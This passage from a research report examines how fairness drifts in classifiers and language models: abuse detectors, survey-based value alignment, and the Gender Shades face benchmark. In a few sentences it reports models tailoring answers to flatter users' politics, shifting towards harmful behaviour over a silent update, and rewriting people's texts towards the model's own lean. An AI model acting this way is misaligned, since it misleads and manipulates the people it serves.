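Existing rules mostly require audits on a fixed schedule, as New York City does each year for hiring tools, or when the system changes. Audits triggered only by changes to the system would have missed the South's drift before 2020. Liu suggests timing audits by the market instead. The county would use sales records to track assessment ratios for cheap and expensive homes, and carry out a full audit when the ratios diverged. This is more practical for an assessor than for a hospital that waits months for diagnoses, because each sale provides a new price to compare with the estimate.

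The choice of price measure would matter, because the mix of homes that sell changes from year to year. In Chicago's cheapest neighbourhoods, the median sale price fell in 2023, while repeat sales of the same homes showed prices rising 5%. If the trigger used medians, the county could therefore misjudge whether assessments were becoming more or less fair. A market-based trigger would also prompt an audit when drift was making assessments fairer, as in the South before 2020, so the county would still have to decide whether anything needed correcting. Liu has not tested whether market-based timing works better than a fixed schedule.

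## Abuse and toxicity classifiers when words and norms change

People decide what counts as abuse, and both their language and their opinions change, so a website that removes abusive posts has nothing like a sale price to check its decisions against. A classifier trained on data from an earlier period can therefore remove harmless posts, miss abuse, or both.

### How a classifier is built

Developers usually build an abuse classifier in four steps:

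1. They collect posts, often by searching for insults or for topics that attract abuse.
2. Several people label each post as abusive or harmless, and the majority decides.
3. A model learns to predict the labels from the text.
4. The website chooses a threshold and hides or reviews any post that scores above it.

The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. However, the labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met only one of these conditions, so the model learned a broader definition of toxicity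 than the published one.

Many newer systems give a language model a written policy along with the post. A website can then change the policy without collecting new labels, but the model still interprets words as they were used in its training data.

### What can age

Words can gain or lose a hostile meaning. In Britain, "gammon" used to mean only ham, but it later became a political insult too. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled 19 English words with both harmless and derogatory senses, looking for everyday words such as "snowflake" that had turned into insults. A fixed list of banned words cannot handle these, because including "snowflake" blocks weather reports and leaving it out misses the insult.

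The targets of abuse change with current events. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) describes a tweet mourning Mahsa Amini, whose case became a focus of protest in Iran in 2022. The tweet insults the authorities, but a model classified it as hatred of women because it mentions "this girl".

Annotators' views can also become outdated. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports that American entertainment in the early 2000s treated the f-word, an anti-gay slur, as acceptable, and that opinion turned against it in the mid-2010s. Annotators from the two periods could label the same joke differently. Direct evidence of such changes is scarce because few datasets record the same annotators' labels over time. For this reason, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) relies on simulated changes in annotators' accuracy.

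### A word with two meanings

Most English speakers know the c-word as a misogynistic insult. In queer slang it can also be praise, meaning "amazing", especially in a feminine way. Suppose a classifier learned from posts in which the word was nearly always an insult, and now flags every post that contains it. It also wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts that don't contain the word, whoever wrote them.

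At release, the word appears in 1% of queer users' harmless posts and in hardly any by other users. The false positive rate is about 3% for queer users and 2% for everybody else. If the word spreads to 6% of queer users' harmless posts, their false positive rate rises to about 8%, while the rate for others stays at 2%. The gap has grown from one percentage point to six without any change to the classifier, and a test set from the time of release would still show a gap of one point.

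If the website stopped flagging the word, it would miss insults against women. To protect both groups, it needs a classifier that can tell the two meanings apart.

In tests on *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, one classifier wrongly flagged 7.8% of the harmless examples and another flagged 31.2%. Reclaimed slurs, which the people they once targeted now use with pride or affection, received the highest scores. The dataset's creators suspect that the classifiers treated the c-word as hostile. They tested the classifiers only once, so their results cannot show whether the problem has grown.

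### Training on one period and testing on another

*Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) was among the first papers to study in detail how abuse classifiers age. Using Italian posts about immigrants, it found that the performance of AlBERTo, an Italian language model, depended heavily on how close in time the training posts were to the test posts. Adding recent examples helped much more than simply adding more examples.

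Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, extended the work to five datasets in four languages. They trained each model once on a random selection of posts and once on the oldest 70%, and tested the second version on the newest 15%. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the true positive rate with the positive predictive value. Each is the average of the score for abusive posts and the score for harmless posts.

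| Dataset and time span | F1, random test | F1, newest posts | Abuse caught, random test | Abuse caught, newest posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism, 33 months | 87.6 | 74.7 | 84% | 40% |
| Italian, hatred of immigrants, Roma and Muslims, 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 50% | 31% |
| Spanish, hate speech, 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 55% | 42% |
| English, general abuse, 10 days | 92.1 | 91.4 | 84% | 77% |
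| Chinese, sexism, 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 64% | 75% |

The Spanish model's F1 score hardly changed, although the model caught a much smaller share of the abuse. In the 33-month English dataset, from 2013 to 2016, the share of abuse caught fell by more than half, while the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged fell from 8.4% to 2.6%. The older model therefore erred mainly by missing abuse rather than by flagging harmless posts.

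Much of the newer abuse in that dataset concerned contestants on an Australian cooking show. The annotators knew the show and labelled attacks on a woman called Kat as sexist, but her name hardly appeared in the model's training data. The newest posts were not harder for every model. A general language model given only an instruction did better on them than on the random selection, perhaps because they contained more swearing. The Chinese result suggests that the choice of posts can matter more than the passage of time. The Chinese posts came from searches for general terms such as "feminism", so the later ones did not depend on one television show.

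*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 large language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over those years. The model may have become less accurate as language changed, but F1, like positive predictive value, also falls when hateful posts become rarer.

The falling share of hateful posts probably explains most of the change in scores. One small model in the study detected no hateful posts, and its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about half in 2017 to under a third in 2022. With those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it detected about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the share of abusive posts the same in their training and test sets.

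The *Hatevolution* study also compared the models' rankings on these posts with their rankings on four fixed hate speech benchmarks. The correlations were weakly negative, between −0.15 and −0.28, but all four confidence intervals included zero. The benchmarks therefore did not reliably predict which models would do well across the years, though the correlations do not show that high scorers do worse.

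Bokaei and colleagues assembled 1,000 Persian tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022. A model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 score of 88 on the 2022 tweets and 58 on the 2013 tweets. The 2013 tweets are older than the model's training data, whereas a website's classifier has to deal with newer posts. Distance in time explains only part of the difference, because a model trained on all ten years still scored 90 on 2022 and only 64 on 2013, and GPT-5, with no training on the tweets, scored 91 and 60. The early tweets seem to be harder for any model, perhaps because their vocabulary was more varied and fewer of them were hateful.

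### Unequal errors between groups

These studies show that performance varies over time, but none compares how error rates changed for different groups of authors or victims, so they are not evidence of growing unfairness. Most evidence on group gaps comes from tests at a single point in time.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the best-known results. In 2019 one team found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Another team trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and every classifier predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English than in standard English. The labels may be part of the cause. In a later experiment, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black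 language as toxic.

The problem persists in tools still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the open model toxic-bert gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard English. This ratio does not measure how many harmless posts a website would remove. If both averages were far below the removal threshold, the difference might lead to few removals.

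Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would report a post if its author belonged to the targeted group, and whether they would report it if the author was an outsider. For posts with the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 14 percentage points if the author was an outsider, but by 42 points if the author was Black. Perspective never gave such a post an identity-attack score below 0.40. In effect, it scored every post as if an outsider had written it, which puts Black users at greater risk of wrongful removal.

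Measuring whether such gaps grow would require dated posts, fresh labels and information about who wrote or was targeted by the abuse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents statistical tests for finding the subgroups in which a model's performance has declined. The tests detected falls in accuracy on comments from news sites, so they can be applied to text once suitable data exist.

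### Language models as moderators

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether language models could recognise reclaimed slurs. They used four general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and four systems built for moderation. The test had 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word, labelled by people in the communities concerned. Newer models have since replaced several of the eight systems, so the results may not describe the best current moderators.

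The systems' agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that called every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, after receiving extra definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, although its makers designed it to check chatbot requests, not social media posts.

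Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed by Black communities, but the labels make this hard to establish. The annotators' agreement with each other about reclamation was again highest for the b-word, at 0.21, and lowest for the n-word, at −0.03. A model cannot agree reliably with a majority vote that is close to random, so the low scores for the n-word may reflect disagreement among the annotators as well as bias in the models. WildGuard's result is more robust, because a system that flags everything fails regardless of which posts are reclaimed.

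### A scoring service that changed without notice

Retraining a classifier is a reasonable repair when language changes, but it also changes the scoring standard for everyone who uses the classifier to measure something. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without numbering the versions and told users it could not announce every update.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by resubmitting RealToxicityPrompts to Perspective. Researchers use this collection of about 100,000 text fragments to test whether language models produce toxic replies. Perspective had rated 21,744 of the prompts as toxic by 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46%. The comparison shows that the scores changed, but not whether they became more accurate or fairer.

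The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had ranked 37 language models by the toxicity of their output, scoring each model when it was added. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output, 24 positions in the ranking changed, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. The average worst-case toxicity score for one method of making models less toxic also fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. Anyone who compared a new method's current score with the older published one could have mistaken this drop for an improvement by the new method.

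Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison at the same time. This will be impossible with Perspective after it closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which gives that date, offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive cannot be used to score new texts. They warn that OpenAI's moderation service could cause the same problem, because its users request the "latest" model and OpenAI may change which model that name refers to.

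### What the remedies achieved and cost

Retraining on recent posts has the best evidence behind it, but discarding older posts can make a classifier perform worse. In the Persian study, Llama 3 models each trained on only 800 tweets from the year of the test averaged 63.5, while one trained on all ten years scored 79.0. The advantage Florio and colleagues found for recent data may therefore depend on having enough of it.

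New labels are expensive to collect. Three native speakers independently labelled each of the 10,000 Persian tweets, a total of 30,000 judgements before anyone settled the disagreements. Language models could do this more cheaply, but Franzese and colleagues warn that the models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive. Using them to relabel old posts could hide the change that a researcher wants to measure.

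Removing words tied to passing events costs less, but it hardly improved the model's recognition of new abuse when Jin and colleagues tried it with the 33-month English dataset. The score on the newest posts rose only from 74.7 to 75.0. The gap between the random test and the newest posts shrank from 12.9 points to 9.9, mostly because the score on the random test fell from 87.6 to 85.0.

Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, which improved some of the systems they tested but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Google's ShieldGemma gained the most overall, and its F1 score for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The definitions lowered its estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A website would remove fewer harmless posts but risk missing more abuse. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard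 could not be adjusted in this way.

Community annotators can recognise meanings that outsiders miss, but they are hard to recruit and often disagree. In a study by Chance and colleagues, 21 of the 54 people who signed up finished. Each received a $45 gift card for labelling 100 posts, so labelling the study's 300 posts cost $945. At that rate, 10,000 posts would cost $31,500. Even on whether a post was derogatory, agreement was no higher than 0.33 for any of the three slurs. A majority vote hides this disagreement, and other annotators might have produced different labels.

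Knowing who wrote a post should help a classifier, since the same words can be friendly from one person and hostile from another. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to infer whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and used its output to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The resulting detector did about as well as a model without that information. Better information about authors might help more, but a website would then have to record or guess its users' sexuality or race, and a leak would expose the people it was trying to protect.

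## Language models used by people whose values differ or have changed

A chatbot's answers about religion, family or politics can fit some users' values better than others'. One reason is that the training data never represented a population's values well, as when people in Jordan use a chatbot trained mostly on American and European text. Friedman and Nissenbaum described this mismatch between assumed and actual users. Another reason is that a population's values change after the developer has collected the training text and human feedback (people's ratings of the model's replies). A model may even be out of date at release, since its training data probably mix attitudes from many years, as *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) points out.

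### How researchers measure the match

Most studies borrow questions from opinion surveys and work in three steps:

1. They put a multiple-choice question to the model.
2. They turn its answers into a distribution, which is the share that goes to each option. They can read off the probability the model gives each option, ask many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state percentages.
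3. They compute how far this distribution is from the answers of a real population.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, use a distance that takes the order of the options into account, so "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. They convert it into an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match:

alignment = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

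With two options, the distance is the difference between the shares choosing the first. Suppose 60% of a population agrees with a statement, and some years later 80% does. The table shows the scores of two models that never change.

| Share of the model's answers that are "agree" | Alignment when 60% of people agree | Alignment when 80% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.61 | 0.81 |

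At first, the model that answers at random scores much better than the one that nearly always gives the majority's answer. After opinion has shifted, the second model scores better. A rising score therefore doesn't show that a developer has kept a model up to date, because the population's opinions may have moved towards the model's answers.

### The early studies

Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's US polls to compare nine models with 60 groups of Americans. Every group's answers were closer to the whole public's than any model's. Models trained without human feedback best matched moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthier people. All the models matched people aged 65 and over poorly, and OpenAI had recruited almost nobody of that age to give feedback.

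Feedback training made the fit worse for both conservatives and liberals. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.772 for very conservative people and 0.774 for liberals. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721. Some of this drop came from overconfidence. The newer model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, so, like the second model in the table, it lost points for giving too little probability to the answers of the minority within each group.

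Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model made by Anthropic 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When it was asked to answer as a Russian would, its answers moved closer to Russian opinion overall, but were sometimes caricatures. For example, it gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable", which only about 31% of Russians chose.

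In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five successive GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions that political scientists use to place countries on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. All five models leaned towards self-expression. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's position and 4.10 from Jordan's.

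Telling a model which country to answer for improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model. With GPT-4o, the distance from Jordan shrank to 0.36, but the distance from Finland grew from 0.20 to 2.43. A developer who added the instruction for every country would have worsened the match for some people whom the model already fitted well.

### Current models

The Western lean persists in newer models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models and found that GPT-5 had the best average match, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, and did not match China especially well. Asking in a country's own language improved the match in more than 82% of the cases tested. Durmus and colleagues had found that answers to questions asked in Russian were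 still closer to American than to Russian opinion. The two findings are compatible, because using Russian can improve the match with Russian opinion without making it better than the match with American opinion.

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (September 2026), Daryani, Bogen and Daepp reported on four newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They used a similar map with a smaller scale, on which the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. When the question named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country reduced the average distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. The models can therefore describe many countries' values fairly well, but someone in Jordan who asks for advice without mentioning Jordan may not benefit from this.

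### Do models fall behind as values change?

Daryani and colleagues also compared the models with two decades of the World Values Survey, which repeats many of its questions in each country every few years. They questioned the models on 40 countries, with and without naming a year. Where a country's answers had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured only 45% to 68% of the movement. In six countries, the answers had reversed direction. The models reproduced both the reversal and at least half the movement in only four of the 24 combinations of these countries and models.

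Without a year in the question, the answers best matched surveys taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, on average. This lag is less certain than it looks, partly because an answer can match an earlier survey but not a future one, so random errors can only increase the average. The direction of the models' errors also only partly fits a lag. Most countries had become more secular and more favourable to self-expression, so an outdated model should place them too low on both. Three of the four models placed countries slightly too close to the traditional end, but three placed them too high on self-expression and none placed them too low.

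Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three survey waves and found that the models best matched the newest. They suggest this is because the feedback is recent and recent text is more plentiful. As the worked example shows, the same pattern would appear if people had moved towards opinions the models already tended to express.

There is little direct evidence that models fit their users less and less well over time. Getting it would require comparing the same model's default answers with a new survey of the same population after its values had changed. World Values Survey waves are years apart, and developers often replace a model sooner. On the map used by Daryani and colleagues, even a country that moved 0.40 units in a decade would move only 0.08 in two years at that rate. That is much less than the 0.49 to 0.62 units that already separate default answers from the average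 country. Opinion on a single question can move faster.

The surveys are also ageing. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and other recent models against answers that people gave between 2017 and 2022. A model that correctly followed a later change in opinion would lose points on such a test, which is a form of evaluation bias. A possible remedy, described in *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), is to train models on successive survey waves so that they can predict the next one. These forecasts could mislead in countries where opinion reverses direction.

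Model updates can change a model's answers much faster than populations change. The GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested varied between secular and traditional values with no trend over time. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on how consistently they treat matched requests from opposing political sides. GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-5 65%, GPT-5.2 43% and GPT-5.5 57%, so newer versions were not reliably more even-handed.

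A model update can also affect groups of users differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The newer version still adjusted its answers to suit conservative users but no longer did so for liberals. The evidence is modest, because the test used 50 conversations per political identity and a single language model graded all the answers, but it shows how a gap between groups could appear without any change in the users.

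Users may not know that a model has been updated, as with Perspective's unannounced retraining. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 under the same model name at two points, two months apart. Over that time, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. There is also some evidence that the mismatch grows as models improve. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found that more capable models differed more from a representative national sample in the moral principles they relied on. He compared all the models with one human baseline, so his result reflects differences between models, not a change in the population's values.

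### How reliable are the survey answers?

A model's answer can depend on things unrelated to values. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models a US census survey and found that they favoured options labelled "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this, the answers were close to random. Such models seem to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, just as the random model in the worked example scored 0.90 with a population split 60 to 40.

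Newer models have the same problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that shuffling the options barely affected their scores, with correlations of at least 0.96 between the original and shuffled versions. They asked the models to state percentages, which may be a steadier method. The high correlation also shows only that the models matched some countries better than others in much the same pattern after shuffling. Individual answers could still have changed.

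The method used to pick a model's answers also affects how closely they match people's. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) let a small Mistral model reason before answering and compared its answers with those of Americans. When he sampled many answers, the squared difference averaged 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When he always took the most probable wording, it was 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Although the sampled answers were close to the American averages, they did not reproduce how a society's opinions go together. People who hold one opinion tend to hold certain others, and the model's answers were linked in a very different pattern from those of any population in the study.

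Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test by Tao and colleagues on 12 models. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%), the variation caused by chance and rewording was larger than the spread between models. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the earlier study. Yet all ten models they could place on the map, including four Chinese ones, fell in its self-expression half under neutral instructions. These results cast more doubt on rankings of individual models than on the general Western lean.

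Even a stable survey answer may not predict what a model tells users in conversation, as Santurkar and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both caution. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a multi-stage role-play test, seven of eight models leaned left and no model's score moved more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. But when people discussed a disputed motion with a model in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the model's stance shifted by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, usually towards neutral, while the people's opinions barely changed.

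### When a mismatch is unfair

Under the 1996 definition, a mismatch of values is bias only if it systematically leads to an unfair outcome. A model that recommends a novel its user finds immoral has probably not treated the user unfairly. A writing assistant that changes what some people say is a more serious case. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), language models rewrote texts that took a side on an issue. Some of the rewrites argued for the other side, and these reversals disproportionately favored the side the model already leaned toward. People whose views differ from the model's lean would then have their message reversed more often than people whose views match it.

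Summaries can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how a 2021 version of GPT-3 inverted or overwrote the values in laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures, although it altered United Nations documents less.

Hiring offers a clearer test because each decision has a definite outcome. Khan and colleagues rewrote cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked models which version they preferred. A model that consistently preferred individualist letters would disadvantage equally qualified applicants from other cultures. But the preferences also changed with the format of the question, so an employer could not safely infer from one such test that a model was biased or fair.

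### Should a model follow current opinion?

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that choosing a model's values is not purely a technical problem and that the people affected should have a say. It suggests asking them regularly, for instance through a vote, and updating the model if their values have changed. Otherwise the model would keep applying the developer's choices, or the opinions of whoever gave feedback years ago, to people who never agreed to them.

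A model that stands still might also hold its users back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with equations in which circumstances change, people learn from experience, and a personal assistant draws its user towards a stored picture of the user's past values. With steady change, and leaving out chance and social influence, the equations imply:

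gap = (speed of change ÷ rate of learning) × (1 + assistant's pull ÷ rate at which it updates its picture)

The gap is the distance between the user's values and those that would suit current circumstances. If the pull and the updating rate are both 0.1, the assistant doubles the gap. With the same pull and an updating rate of 0.01, the gap is 11 times as large as it would be without the assistant. This is a reason to keep assistants up to date, but the size of the effect depends on the strength of the pull, which is assumed here and which nobody has measured over years of use.

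Opponents reply that current opinion can be wrong. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that training on today's preferences also builds in today's moral blind spots, and cites the abolition of slavery as an example of progress made by overcoming such blind spots. A model that followed majority opinion in a slaveholding society would have argued against abolition. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that majority values can burden minorities, and treats preferences as evidence about what a model should do, not as the final standard. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes that every model be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and adapt to local values only within those limits.

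The best answer to this proposal is that somebody still has to set the limits, and a company's judgement is not obviously better than the public's. Lawfulness would not have helped the abolitionists either, since slavery was legal. But regular votes do not remove the need for limits, and *AI Finds A Way* itself accepts that majority rule may need to be balanced against protecting minorities.

The case for following public opinion is strongest when a user asks what people in a country believe, because an outdated answer is wrong. It is much weaker when a model helps decide how to treat somebody. One survey question that Durmus and colleagues used asks whether men make better business executives than women. In a country where most people agree, a hiring model that reflected that view would score well on alignment and still discriminate against women.

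## Gender Shades: face benchmarks made up mostly of lighter-skinned people

The face analysis products in this section were already unfair when customers bought them, whereas most of the systems discussed so far became, or may have become, unfair after release. The usual benchmarks contained too few of the affected people to reveal the problem. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

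### Who was in the older benchmarks

Researchers often build large face datasets by running a face detector over photographs from the web. If the detector tends to miss a group, that group will be scarce in the dataset. LFW, a well-known set of celebrity photographs, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. A face recognition system scored 97.35% on it in 2014, but its developers gave no separate results by race or sex.

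The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a benchmark called IJB-A in 2015. Its makers wanted geographical diversity and chose the images without a face detector. Adience, from 2014, tested how well software guesses sex and age. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled one photograph of each person in both sets by skin type. They then compared the sets with their own Pilot Parliaments Benchmark:

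| | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled | 500 | 2,194 | 1,270 |
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

About 80% of the people in IJB-A were lighter-skinned, despite its makers' aims, and only 22 were darker-skinned women. An error rate of 35% measured on those women alone would have had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

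### Building the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits from the websites of six national parliaments. They wanted roughly equal numbers of women and men, so they chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) that ranked high for women's representation. Politicians were convenient subjects because their identities are public and the parliaments' licences allowed reuse of the photographs.

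Gender Shades labelled faces by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can look very different. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and judge skin cancer risk. Three annotators, including both researchers, proposed labels, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a label that was off by one type usually left the face in the same group. The scale is coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types cover people usually seen as white.

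The annotators judged sex from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They used only two categories because the products returned only two answers. Gender Shades acknowledges that these categories do not adequately represent transgender people.

The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to work better on people from the region where the systems were developed. The benchmark included no Asian parliament, so they could hardly test this. They ran all three products in April and May 2017. In their documentation, none of the companies reported accuracy on an existing benchmark for guessing sex.

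### Why sex or skin type alone was not enough

The products made the following errors on the new benchmark:

| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
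| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but the published numbers are consistent only if the paper swapped its labels for positive predictive value and true positive rate. If so, each error rate is the share of a group that a product misclassified, as in the table.

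IBM's error rate of 20.3% for women combines rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 7.1% for lighter-skinned women. Its rate of 22.4% for darker-skinned people likewise combines the 34.7% for women with 12.0% for men. If the results had been broken down only by gender or only by skin color, the highest error rate would have appeared to be about one in five, when it was more than one in three.

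The results for Face++ show the problem even more clearly. Its error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people hides a large difference between men and women. It misclassified only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, its best result for any of the four groups, but 34.5% of darker-skinned women.

A breakdown by sex would have hidden errors on darker-skinned women even more on IJB-A, an older benchmark, because they were only 18% of the women in it, compared with 48% in the new benchmark. If IBM's error rates for the four groups had been the same on IJB-A, its error rate for all women would have been 12.0%.

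### The same product on an old and a new benchmark

IBM's overall error rate on each benchmark is the average of its error rates for the four groups, weighted by each group's share of the test set. The table shows how many percentage points each group adds to the overall rate.

| | IBM's error rate | Share of IJB-A | Points added | Share of Pilot Parliaments | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
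| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 4.4% | 1.53 | 21.3% | 7.39 |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 16.0% | 1.92 | 25.0% | 3.00 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 20.2% | 1.43 | 23.3% | 1.65 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 59.4% | 0.18 | 30.3% | 0.09 |
| Overall error | | | 5.1% | | 12.1% |

With IJB-A's mix of people, the error rate of IBM's product would have been less than half its rate on the new Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. With Adience's mix, it would have been 6.6%. Microsoft's error rate would have been 2.2% with IJB-A's mix, compared with 6.3% on the new benchmark.

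Buolamwini and Gebru published all four group shares for each benchmark, but the calculation assumes that each group's error rate would be the same on IJB-A's photographs. Those photographs vary more in pose and lighting, so IBM's real score on IJB-A might well have been worse than 5.1%.

If IBM had eliminated every error on darker-skinned women, its overall error rate would have fallen by 7.4 percentage points on the new benchmark but only 1.5 on IJB-A.

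### Was skin colour the cause?

Differences between the photographs are another possible explanation. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people in the benchmark were members of African parliaments, and the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. The effect of poorer photographs could therefore have been mistaken for an effect of skin type.

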